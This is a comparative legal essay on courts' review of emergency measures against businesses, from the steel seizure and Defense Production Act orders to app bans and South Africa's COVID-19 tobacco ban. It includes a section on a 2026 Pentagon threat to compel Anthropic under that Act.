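### COVID-19: ten derogations

In the spring of 2020 governments across Europe closed shops, factories and restaurants and confined people to their homes. Ten of the 47 states in the Council of Europe notified derogations: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. The United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands were among the 37 that did not, although several of them imposed equally strict lockdowns. Albania, Estonia and Georgia included the right to property in their notices. The other notices mostly concerned movement, assembly and similar individual rights.

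Scholars disagreed about whether derogating would protect rights better. On 1 April 2020 the legal scholar Alan Greene argued on Strasbourg Observers that states should derogate. He thought that the usual hostility to emergency powers led people to overlook that these powers can protect the legal order. A formal derogation marks restrictions as exceptional and requires the government to report when they end. If a state instead defends a national lockdown under the normal rules, its courts may come to accept as normal what they once would have allowed only in an emergency. The argument against derogating is that it may be unnecessary, because the Convention already lets states limit movement, assembly and property to protect health, and that it could encourage governments with worse motives to suspend rights.

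The court first had the chance to settle the argument in *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), but did not do so. Romania had derogated from freedom of movement, and a man complained that its lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. The judges decided that the lockdown did not amount to detention under Article 5, the only right he had invoked, so they did not have to consider whether Romania's derogation was valid.

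## Steel mills, supply orders and app bans in the United States

The US Constitution has no counterpart to Article 15 of the European Convention. It allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during a rebellion or invasion, but otherwise makes no special provision for emergencies. A president who wants to act against a company in a crisis needs a power that already exists in the Constitution or a statute, so American judges look for that power first.

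US judges also have less reason than European judges to go further, because US law has no general proportionality test. The Fifth Amendment requires due process of law before the government deprives anyone of property, and compensation when it takes property for public use. The owner of a lawfully seized factory can therefore claim payment, but usually cannot get the factory back by showing that the seizure was unnecessary. Courts uphold most other economic restrictions if they are rationally connected to a legitimate aim. They look closely at whether a milder measure would have worked mainly when an order restricts a right such as free speech.

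### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their workers could not agree on new contracts. The United Steelworkers announced that it would strike when the old contracts ran out on 31 December. President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which administered federal wage controls, and the union put off the strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the board recommended a settlement, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

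A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He argued that nearly all weapons contain steel and that a stoppage would put soldiers in Korea in greater danger. Daily management hardly changed. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government, and the firms could still pay dividends. But the order also let Sawyer set the workers' terms of employment, which were the subject of the dispute. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said he would accept whatever it decided, but Congress took no action.

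The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a federal judge ordered Sawyer to end the seizure, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. On 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

The government had argued that the companies did not need an interim injunction because they could claim money later. The majority doubted that the companies could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and thought that losses from government control of a working business would be hard to measure. Justice Felix Frankfurter also rejected the argument that the public's need for steel justified denying the injunction. He reasoned that presidents use such powers only when they believe a great public interest is at stake, so if that interest were enough to defeat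 an injunction, no court could ever examine the power.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the court, found that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. The government did not claim that a statute did. Black did not think the president's command of the armed forces included the power to take over businesses at home to stop a labour dispute from interrupting production. He reasoned that deciding when the state may take private property was a job for Congress "in both good and bad times", however badly the army needed steel.

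### The alternatives Truman passed over

Congress had given Truman several other ways to respond. He could have appointed a board of inquiry under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 and asked a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days, after which he would have had to report to Congress. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed him to seize a plant that failed to fill a government order. The Defense Production Act allowed him to take land and buildings by condemnation, a court procedure in which the government pays the owner. Government lawyers called that act's seizure provisions "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

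The majority relied heavily on these statutes, but it did not apply a less-drastic-means test. Two of the three alternatives themselves allowed the government to take a company's property, and they counted against Truman because he had not met the conditions Congress had attached to them. Frankfurter found that Congress had authorised seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits and safeguards. In 1947 Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent dangerous strikes, but the House of Representatives rejected the proposal by more than three to one. Frankfurter gave that refusal the same force as an explicit ban.

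A proportionality test would have required evidence on questions such as how much steel the armed forces had in reserve and whether another 80 days would have produced a settlement. Taft-Hartley would have kept the workers from striking for those 80 days but left the companies in possession of their mills. The government could also have let the companies raise their prices enough to cover higher wages, but Truman thought this would wreck the price controls Congress had asked him to run. The majority did not need to decide whether he was right about any of this.

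### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought that presidential power varies with the position Congress has taken. His separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. It describes three situations:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the action has a heavy burden.
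2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only if Congress has no authority over the subject.

The steel seizure fell into Jackson's third category because Congress had set its own procedures for taking industrial property and Truman had used none of them. A firm that relies on Jackson's scheme therefore has to study what Congress has enacted or refused to enact, which matters much more than the harm the order does to its business.

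Jackson also explained why he would not let judges create an emergency power that Congress had withheld. He suspected that the framers of the Constitution had left one out because emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Germany, where governments after the First World War used a constitutional power to suspend rights more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. He concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

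Other members of the majority left more room for necessity. Justice Tom Clark thought that when Congress has set no procedure, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is. Justice Harold Burton did not rule out a seizure in the face of invasion or attack. Frankfurter declined to say what he would have thought of a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. A president facing a new kind of danger that Congress has not legislated on could therefore cite three of the six majority justices to argue that urgency or restraint justified an action.

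### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, objected that the majority had treated the gravity of the emergency as legally irrelevant. The U.S. Supreme Court had undisputed evidence of a war with more than 108,000 American casualties. Congress had appropriated $130 billion since June 1950 for defence and aid to allies, and these programmes depended on steel. Vinson argued that a president who must carry out those programmes may act to save them from collapse, and said the majority had reduced the president to a messenger boy. He compared the seizure to a judge's temporary order that keeps things as they are until the case is decided.

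Vinson also argued from history that presidents had seized railways, coal mines and factories without clear statutory authority, and that Jackson himself, as attorney general in 1941, had defended President Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant. Jackson replied that the aircraft case was too different to count as a precedent. Vinson further argued that Truman had no alternatives left, since the Wage Stabilization Board had already delayed the strike for 99 days, longer than Taft-Hartley could have, and that no statute prohibited a seizure.

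Vinson's opinion came closest to asking whether the seizure was necessary, and he concluded that it was. The companies might have done worse if the court had weighed military need instead of concentrating on the president's power. After the ruling, the government returned the mills and the workers went on strike for 53 days. Truman asked Congress to authorise another seizure, but it refused.

### Dames & Moore: when Congress says nothing

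Jackson's scheme can also favour the government. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict transactions in response to a foreign threat, and froze Iranian government assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, sued for about $3.4 million that it said Iran owed it for nuclear power plant studies. It won, and a court attached Iranian funds, setting them aside to pay the debt. The agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981 sent such claims to an international tribunal. To carry it out, the government cancelled the attachments, and President Ronald Reagan suspended the lawsuits.

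In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled for the government by eight votes to one (abridged in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). Justice William Rehnquist held that IEEPA authorised cancelling the attachments. He reasoned that Congress had meant frozen assets to be a "bargaining chip" for the president, which creditors across the country could use up if each attached a share. The measure therefore fell into Jackson's first category, and the company could not meet the heavy burden of showing that it was unlawful.

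The suspension of the lawsuits was harder to justify because IEEPA covers transactions in foreign property, and Rehnquist agreed that a lawsuit to establish a debt is not one. He still upheld the suspension because Congress had given presidents wide discretion in related statutes, had long accepted that presidents settled claims against foreign governments, and had not objected to this agreement. In a passage that Open Casebook reproduces, he placed executive actions on a spectrum from those Congress has explicitly authorised to those it has explicitly prohibited.

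Congress did not act after either Truman's seizure of the steel mills or Reagan's suspension of claims against Iran, but the justices counted its silence only in Reagan's favor. They reasoned that Congress had refused to create a seizure power in 1947 but had accepted presidential claims settlements for many years. Rehnquist insisted that the claims ruling was narrow and gave presidents no general power to settle claims. Its reasoning is hard to confine to hostage agreements, however, because a government lawyer can find a statute granting broad discretion in most areas of national security.

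The court did not consider whether a different agreement might have cost American creditors less. Dames & Moore could take its claim to the tribunal, and the justices left it free to seek compensation from the US government. The firm's main protection was possible compensation, as it is for the owner of a seized factory.

### Supply orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act

A president who orders a company to act can usually rely on a statute. Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and has extended it many times. Its powers to compel are in Title I, and a supply order within those powers starts in Jackson's first category.

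Title I of the Defense Production Act sets a low threshold for its use. Its main section, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, applies to contracts that the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The word "appropriate" allows orders that are useful but not necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains that Congress has gradually widened "national defense" to cover natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. Title I does not require an emergency, so a firm cannot challenge an order by arguing that none exists. Congress told agencies to write rules for using Title I "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions".

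Once the president has decided that an order promotes national defence, Title I provides powers of increasing severity. The mildest lets the government give defence orders priority and make any firm capable of the work accept them. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government cannot use this power to make individuals work for it.

The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate. The statute sets almost no limits on this power, but the Commerce Department has added some. Under *Allocation Actions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department may allocate supplies only if priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must prepare a plan that states the objective, assesses the effect on the civilian market and describes any steps to limit the damage.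 It must also treat suppliers equitably and give each order a start and end date.

An allocation order can reserve part of a firm's capacity, cap how much of a material anyone may use for a given purpose, or direct a firm to do something or stop doing it. The rules specifically allow orders to stop or reduce production of an item. A statute known for compelling firms to supply goods can therefore also support an order to stop producing them.

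The strictest conditions apply when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must make two findings:

1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence.
2. The government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution so much that it causes appreciable hardship.

Under the department's rules, the commerce secretary puts these findings in writing and sends them through two White House advisers to the president, who must approve them. Congress first added limits on civilian controls in 1952 and tightened them in 1953, as the Korean War was ending.

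### Do the findings work as a less-drastic-means test?

The words "cannot otherwise be met" in the second finding resemble a less-drastic-means test, since officials have to consider what would happen without the controls. But the relevant hardship is that of the civilian market as a whole, so a measure could ruin one supplier and still satisfy the finding if it spared everyone else a shortage. The clause also covers only controls on a material's general distribution, so an order that makes one firm serve one government customer would probably not trigger it.

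The findings also require little explanation. On 18 March 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, President Donald Trump found that the health and medical resources needed against the virus, including ventilators and protective equipment, met both criteria. He made the finding in a single sentence that did not discuss alternatives, and he let the health secretary add further items. A firm would have trouble contesting such a finding in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing military bases, that judges cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion.

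Congress wrote a stricter condition for energy. To use Title I to increase domestic energy supplies, the president must find that the goods or services are scarce, critical and essential, and that the goal "cannot reasonably be accomplished" without the power. This comes close to requiring that no milder means be reasonably available. The condition applies even to priority orders, which need no such finding elsewhere in Title I.

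Title III of the act, which covers loans, purchases and other incentives, has a similar condition. Before the government buys or promises to buy output to expand an industry, the president normally has to determine that this is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. The government does not have to compare alternatives in this way before ordering a firm to fill a defence contract first. The president can waive the Title III conditions in an emergency. Trump did so for medical supplies in March 2020, and *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Akin, records an October 2026 waiver for petroleum production and refining.

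The closest thing in Title I to a general less-drastic-means test is therefore the Commerce Department's own rule that priority orders come before allocation. A firm can cite that rule against the department, which must follow its regulations while they are in force but can also amend them. The rule covers only the choice between those two government powers, so it does not require officials to consider a voluntary contract or another supplier.

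### The DPA and AI developers

The government first used the DPA on AI developers to obtain information. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on their training of the most powerful models, the security of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order relied on Title VII, which lets the government collect information from industry. This duty was much less intrusive than a supply order because companies could keep building and selling their models. Republicans still criticised it as overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

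In February 2026 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened a far more drastic use of the DPA, against the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, however, Hegseth had given the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. He warned that otherwise the government would use the DPA to obtain the technology on its own terms.

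In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and distinguished two demands he might make. The government could ask for Claude as it was, without the contractual limits on its use, or it could order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions the company had trained into it.

The government could argue that its first demand was for the same product on different terms. The model would have the same weights and abilities, and Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary or appropriate. Anthropic could answer that its usage limits are part of the service, that it sells Claude to nobody without them, and that the government was therefore asking for a new product. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security believe that the act can force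 a company to accept orders for things it does not normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this.

The regulations partly support Anthropic's position. A company may ordinarily refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The allocation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also forbid a supplier to impose terms that differ from those it used before the order. Anthropic's limits were already in its contract, and the rules appear to treat such earlier terms as the starting point, although they do not expressly require the government to accept them.

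Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language from Congress before accepting that a statute grants a vast power. Rozenshtein noted that the Supreme Court had recently relied on it against Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine has less force against the DPA, because Congress plainly intended to let presidents direct parts of the economy. Rozenshtein thought that neither side was certain to win on the first demand, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

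Forced retraining would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the DPA defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would have a stronger basis under the DPA than the FBI had under the All Writs Act, which is a general procedural statute. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's choices about how its model behaves count as the company's own expression, a question American courts have not settled.

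Under a European proportionality test, Anthropic would have had the obvious argument at the third question that the Pentagon could have bought from other suppliers or limited its demand to the specific uses it needed. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI for classified work as well. Officials might have replied that no other model was as good for a particular task, and a court would then have had to examine the evidence. Title I gives a firm no clear place to make this argument. The availability of other suppliers could still matter if retraining or the removal of limits raised a First Amendment question.

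Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected to the threat on political grounds. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren says that Congress did not pass the act to help officials "extort American companies". Both senators warned that using it this way would destroy its bipartisan support. No court ruled on the threat. By that Friday, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped it and moved to exclude Anthropic from defence work as a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it was difficult to call the company a risk while also claiming that national defence could not do without it. He had also noted that a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without an order, in which case no judge considers whether the order would have been lawful.

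### The WeChat and TikTok orders of 2020

Orders against apps affect their users' speech, which gives American judges a reason to consider alternatives. On 6 August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to order restrictions on two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok (video) and WeChat (messaging). He said they could give the Chinese government access to Americans' data. In September the Commerce Department listed the transactions it would prohibit, including distributing the apps through US app stores and hosting their data. Like the British direction against Bank Mellat, the rules worked mainly by stopping other firms from dealing with the target.

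A group of WeChat users, not its owner Tencent, brought the first successful challenge. On 19 September, the day before the ban was due to start, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco suspended it. She found that the ban raised serious First Amendment questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. She also found that the government had considerable evidence about the threat from China but little evidence that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. Less drastic options she named included barring the app from government devices, as Australia had done, and taking other steps to secure data.

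The courts decided the TikTok cases mostly on whether the president had the legal power to impose the restrictions. IEEPA does not let a president regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of informational materials such as films and photographs. In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols suspended the app-store ban on 27 September because TikTok's users were exchanging such material. In Philadelphia, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked further restrictions on 30 October in a case brought by three TikTok creators. Both judges found that the government was at least indirectly regulating what the statute protects, although the government said it was regulating business transactions.

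Nichols went further when he suspended the remaining restrictions on 7 December. He found that the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not adequately considered an obvious and reasonable alternative to a ban. Administrative law allows courts to set aside an agency's decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Officials must consider the serious options and rationally explain why they rejected them, but they do not have to choose the mildest measure that would work. An agency that loses on this ground may therefore be able to issue the same order again with better reasons.

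All these rulings were interim, and Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021, before any appeal court had given a full ruling on them.

### TikTok v. Garland

In April 2024 Congress gave the government the power that IEEPA had not provided. A new statute prohibited app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it to an owner outside Chinese control. TikTok could no longer argue that the president had exceeded his authority, so it relied on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court heard argument on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law unanimously a week later.

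The court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law must serve an important aim and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The justices chose it over strict scrutiny because they found that protecting the data of 170 million American users had nothing to do with the content of the videos. Strict scrutiny usually applies when the government targets speech for its content, and it requires the government to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim.

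TikTok argued that Congress could instead have required warnings to users or restricted data sharing. It also argued that the government could have accepted a security agreement that ByteDance had negotiated with officials, under which outsiders would have monitored the company's handling of American data. The court held that these options did not change the result. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law can survive even if a milder one would have served the government's purpose adequately, as long as the law is not substantially broader than necessary. This standard gives the government more room than the Canadian test in *Hutterian Brethren*.

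TikTok also complained that Congress had singled it out while other companies collected similar data. The justices accepted the different treatment because of the app's size, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to Chinese control. They added that a government may address a problem one part at a time. The majority in *Bank Mellat* had rejected a similar choice of target, but in that case the British Treasury had not shown that the bank posed a greater danger than its competitors.

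Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test but thought the law would pass strict scrutiny anyway. He gave weight to the years that officials had spent negotiating with TikTok before concluding that only a sale would work. The 2020 bans, by contrast, had followed within weeks of Trump's orders, and Nichols had found that the government had not adequately considered alternatives. Gorsuch's approach suggests that a government can improve its position by trying milder measures first, even where the law does not require it.

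Trump returned to office the day after the statute took effect and told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He extended the pause several times, into January 2026, while officials arranged a sale. The extensions would have been useful evidence for TikTok on whether the January 2025 deadline was necessary, but the Supreme Court ruled before the first of them. They do not prove that there was no danger, since a government may tolerate a risk for a while to obtain a better solution.

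## South Africa's tobacco ban and other COVID-19 orders to stop trading

The American app cases are hard to compare because they involved different orders and statutes. Two South African cases from 2020 are easier to compare, because in both a group from the tobacco trade challenged the same emergency regulation, though in different courts. The group that argued the regulation was irrational lost, while the group that argued it was unnecessary and violated constitutional rights won on much the same medical evidence.

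### The ban and the government's reasons

On 15 March 2020 Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, the minister for cooperative governance, declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act of 2002. The act's last-resort clause is weak because a minister may declare a disaster either if existing laws and contingency plans are inadequate or if "other special circumstances" warrant it. Dlamini-Zuma relied on the second ground.

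When the lockdown began on 26 March, shops could sell only essential goods, which did not include tobacco. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced on 23 April that cigarettes would go back on sale in May. Six days later, after a public consultation on the next stage of the lockdown, Dlamini-Zuma said they would not. On 1 June, Regulation 45 replaced an earlier version of the ban and prohibited the sale of tobacco, e-cigarettes and related products except for export. She withdrew it on 17 August. The Mail & Guardian's *Tobacco industry argues Dlamini-Zuma’s bid to appeal adverse ruling on the ban* (2021) puts the whole ban at 143 days. Botswana and India were the only other countries to stop tobacco sales during a lockdown, while France, Italy and Spain let tobacconists stay open as essential shops.

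The government gave two health reasons for the ban. Some smokers share lit cigarettes, which could pass on the virus. Smokers also seemed more likely to become seriously ill, and South Africa had only about 3,300 intensive care beds. The minister reasoned that if 1% of the country's 8 million smokers caught the virus and 5% of those needed intensive care, they would need 4,000 beds.

### Why the traders' association lost

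The Fair-Trade Independent Tobacco Association (FITA) challenged the ban in the High Court in Pretoria. Its lawyers confirmed that they were not relying on constitutional rights. They argued that the ban failed a test that every exercise of public power in South Africa has to meet, because it had no rational connection with controlling the virus. The court dismissed the claim on 26 June in *Fair-Trade Independent Tobacco Association v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2020).

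The minister had cited research suggesting that smokers were 2.4 times as likely as non-smokers to need intensive care or a ventilator, or to die. She also cited the World Health Organization (WHO), which had reported an association between smoking and severe disease in hospital patients. FITA pointed to other studies that found no link, and to some suggesting that nicotine might protect people. The three judges refused to decide whose studies were better. They accepted that the science was still developing, and held that the minister's material gave her a rational basis for acting.

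The judges also required little evidence that the ban worked. A government-backed survey found that 88% of smokers had been unable to buy cigarettes in the first weeks of the lockdown. A later survey by the University of Cape Town found that 90% of those still smoking had bought cigarettes illegally. The judges accepted the ban as effective enough because even the second survey showed some people giving up smoking.

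FITA also argued that milder measures were available. The minister said she had considered shorter trading hours, like those for alcohol, but thought that smokers would remain at risk whatever the hours. The judges did not examine this answer closely, because courts applying a rationality test do not consider whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough.

The Disaster Management Act sets a stricter condition, letting the minister use her powers "only to the extent that this is necessary" for purposes such as protecting the public. FITA raised this point late, but the judges addressed it. They read "necessary" as "reasonably necessary" and held that a rational connection was enough, because they thought it illogical to demand more of a minister facing a matter of life and death. On that reading, the condition added almost nothing to the rationality test.

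### What the state had to prove against British American Tobacco

British American Tobacco South Africa, the country's largest cigarette maker, sued in the Western Cape with another manufacturer, farmers, retailers and individual smokers. African News Agency's *Batsa papers submit Dlamini-Zuma is playing smoke and mirrors with constitution* (2020) reports the company's argument that the Pretoria ruling was wrong and did not bind the Western Cape judges. The claimants relied on the rights to dignity, privacy, bodily and psychological integrity, freedom of trade, and property. Under section 36 of the South African constitution, once a claimant shows that a law limits a right, the state must prove that the limit is reasonable and justifiable, taking into account factors that include whether less restrictive means were available.

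The minister argued for a return to the easier rationality test because the ban mainly affected freedom of trade and only incidentally affected smokers. The appeal judges rejected this because she herself had said she wanted to reduce smoking. The manufacturers therefore benefited from having their customers join them in the case, much as the American restrictions on WeChat first failed because of its users' rights.

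The Western Cape judges heard the case in early August and ruled on 11 December, almost four months after the ban had ended. TimesLIVE's *Lockdown cigarette ban does not withstand constitutional scrutiny, says WC High Court* (2020) quotes their finding that the government had "not shown that regulation 45 reduced or acted to reduce the strain" on health care. The government appealed and, according to Engineering News' *Govt adamant about pursuing appeal against cigarette ban ruling*, maintained that its evidence did far more than supply a rational basis. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa unanimously dismissed the appeal in June 2022 in *Minister of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs v British American Tobacco* (2022).

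Judge Schippers, who wrote the judgment, broke the government's main health argument into four claims that the minister had to prove:

1. Smoking makes COVID-19 more severe.
2. Giving up for the length of the ban would reverse or reduce that effect.
3. The ban materially reduced the number of smokers.
4. The reduction would free enough intensive care beds to make a real difference to hospitals.

Schippers found the science on the first claim mixed and inconclusive. The minister's own expert, a professor of public health, conceded that the literature contained evidence on both sides. The professor cited five studies that supported the minister, but Schippers noted that she could not have considered them because they appeared after she made the regulation.

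The second claim was the weakest because nobody had data showing that a few weeks without cigarettes would make COVID-19 milder. Medical evidence from both sides attributed the damage to years of smoking. Schippers thought the minister had not realised she needed to prove that a short break would help. The Pretoria judges had never asked about this because they accepted a general link between smoking and severe illness as enough.

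Schippers was less convincing on the third claim. An economist for the minister estimated that between 10% and 15% of smokers, or roughly a million people, had quit because they could not afford black-market prices. Schippers called this argument "constitutionally perverse" because it depended on illegal sales to make the ban effective. He also wrote that about 90% of smokers had kept smoking. The figure in the Cape Town survey was 84%, and that survey had closed three weeks before regulation 45 took effect. A million fewer smokers would have been a substantial result if quitting briefly had protected them.

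On the fourth claim, government counsel described the assumption that 1% of smokers would be infected as merely "illustrative". The tobacco companies calculated that the ban would have kept about 16 people out of intensive care, but Schippers did not rely on their figure. The minister had the burden of proof and had offered no evidence of her own.

### The tax alternative

The judges also identified milder measures. The government could have run an awareness campaign against sharing cigarettes, as it had against sharing spoons at funerals. It could have reduced smoking by raising excise duty until legal cigarettes cost as much as illegal ones, whose top price had risen from 4 rand to 14 rand each. The higher duty would have priced out the same smokers and raised money for more hospital beds. One campaign group estimated that the ban was costing the state 35 million rand a day in lost duty.

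This is an unusually concrete answer to the less-drastic-means test, because it used the minister's own account of how the ban worked. Schippers did not discuss one objection to it. Smugglers pay no duty, so they could have undercut heavily taxed cigarettes, and some smokers deterred by the ban might have kept smoking. The government could have raised this objection under the German formula, which counts only equally effective alternatives, but the tax would probably have sufficed under the "real and substantial" wording of Canada's *Hutterian Brethren* case.

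### "Strictly necessary"

The ban also failed under the Disaster Management Act. Schippers held that "necessary" meant "strictly necessary" or "essential", and that a court had to decide this on the facts, whatever the minister believed. He noted that the Constitutional Court had already read the word that way in the act's section on local disasters, in a case about a municipality that demolished people's homes. He also reasoned that the minister's powers could temporarily override other statutes and that a declared disaster was meant to be short. The minister could ban sales of a product other than alcohol, but only when a ban was strictly necessary. This one was not, so Regulation 45 was ultra vires.

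The judges expressly overruled the Pretoria decision. FITA had argued for this strict reading, so it did not lose solely because it chose the wrong kind of claim. In applying the same statutory word, one court had accepted a plausible theory while another had required proof.

The Supreme Court of Appeal had dismissed most of a challenge to the wider lockdown rules in *Esau* (2021). Schippers accepted that a government may sometimes rely on reasonable inferences without data, but not when it has failed to prove its case and strong objective evidence points the other way. Even so, his second requirement would be hard to meet early in any new epidemic, when nobody has had time to study how quickly a risk falls. If a government has to prove each link in a causal chain, it may be unable to take precautions that later turn out to have been wise.

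The minister also defended the ban as temporary. The judges answered that traders had not known when it would end, and that she had considered keeping it for a year. British American Tobacco had lost more than 2 billion rand in revenue in the first nine weeks. Tobacco farmers could not sell their harvest and did not qualify for the relief fund for other farmers. The Western Cape court had made each side pay its own legal costs, because the minister had needed to act quickly when little was known. The appeal judges also reversed that decision and ordered the government to pay.

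### Germany's emergency brake

German judges gave the state much more discretion. In April 2021 parliament passed a law known as the "federal emergency brake". It applied automatically in any district where new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people per week for three days. People there could meet only one person from outside their household and had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., with some exceptions. The law also restricted shops, restaurants and cultural venues. In November the Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) upheld the contact limits and the curfew.

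The decision did not settle whether the business closures were lawful. The court's press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), explains that the complaints about the law's other restrictions were inadmissible. The decision matters to firms because of how the judges dealt with uncertainty.

The judges began with the rule that when a measure seriously restricts a fundamental right, the state may not simply resolve every factual doubt against the people affected. But if the legislature is protecting something as important as life, and reliable knowledge is not yet available, judges ask only whether its assessment of the evidence was "tenable", meaning that it could reasonably be defended. They assess a forecast by what the legislature could have known when it acted, so a forecast that later proves wrong does not make the law unsuitable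 from the start.

Tenability is a lenient standard, but the evidence was considerably stronger than in South Africa. Twelve medical and scientific bodies answered the court's questions, and although they disagreed about where and when most infections happened, they agreed that fewer contacts meant fewer infections. When the law passed, more than 5,000 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care and only 6.9% of the population had received two vaccine doses. The South African minister had no comparable expert agreement that a short break from smoking would help.

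To decide whether the measures were necessary, the judges applied their usual test of whether a milder alternative would be equally effective. Masks and distancing did not pass because they reduced the risk from meetings but did not remove it. Some complainants wanted stricter rules for workplaces instead, but the judges said that moving a burden onto third parties does not make a measure milder. The same reasoning would defeat a closed business's argument that the state should have closed a different business.

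The judges allowed this leeway partly because parliament has the democratic authority to settle conflicts between major interests. A single minister who issues an order against one firm has a weaker claim to that leeway, particularly if the statute lets the minister act only when necessary.

### Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo

The US Supreme Court took a stricter approach on 25 November 2020, in a case about worship. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York had limited religious services to 10 people in "red" zones, where infections were highest, and to 25 in surrounding "orange" zones. Businesses that the state classed as essential, including acupuncture clinics and campsites, had no such limit in red zones. In orange zones, even most non-essential businesses could decide how many people to admit.

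The justices voted five to four to suspend the limits while the litigation continued. The majority applied strict scrutiny because the rules treated places of worship worse than many businesses. It accepted that slowing the virus was a compelling aim, but found the limits far tighter than the evidence justified. New York had not shown that the diocese's churches or the synagogues in the case had spread the disease. The state could have tied attendance to the size of the building, since admitting more than ten people to a 1,000-seat church hardly seemed more dangerous than other activities the state allowed.

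The majority did not ask whether a limit based on seating would have been exactly as effective. Under the German formula, such a limit might not have counted as an alternative at the necessity step, because a larger congregation brings at least some extra risk. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the comparison with shops was medically wrong, since worshippers sit together indoors for an hour or more, talking and singing. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented because Cuomo had already reclassified the areas, so the limits no longer applied to the churches and synagogues that had sued. The majority acted anyway because Cuomo could restore the limits at any time.

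The owner of a closed shop in New York could not have relied on this reasoning, because the closure did not burden religious exercise. Much like FITA, the owner could have invoked little more than a rationality test.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

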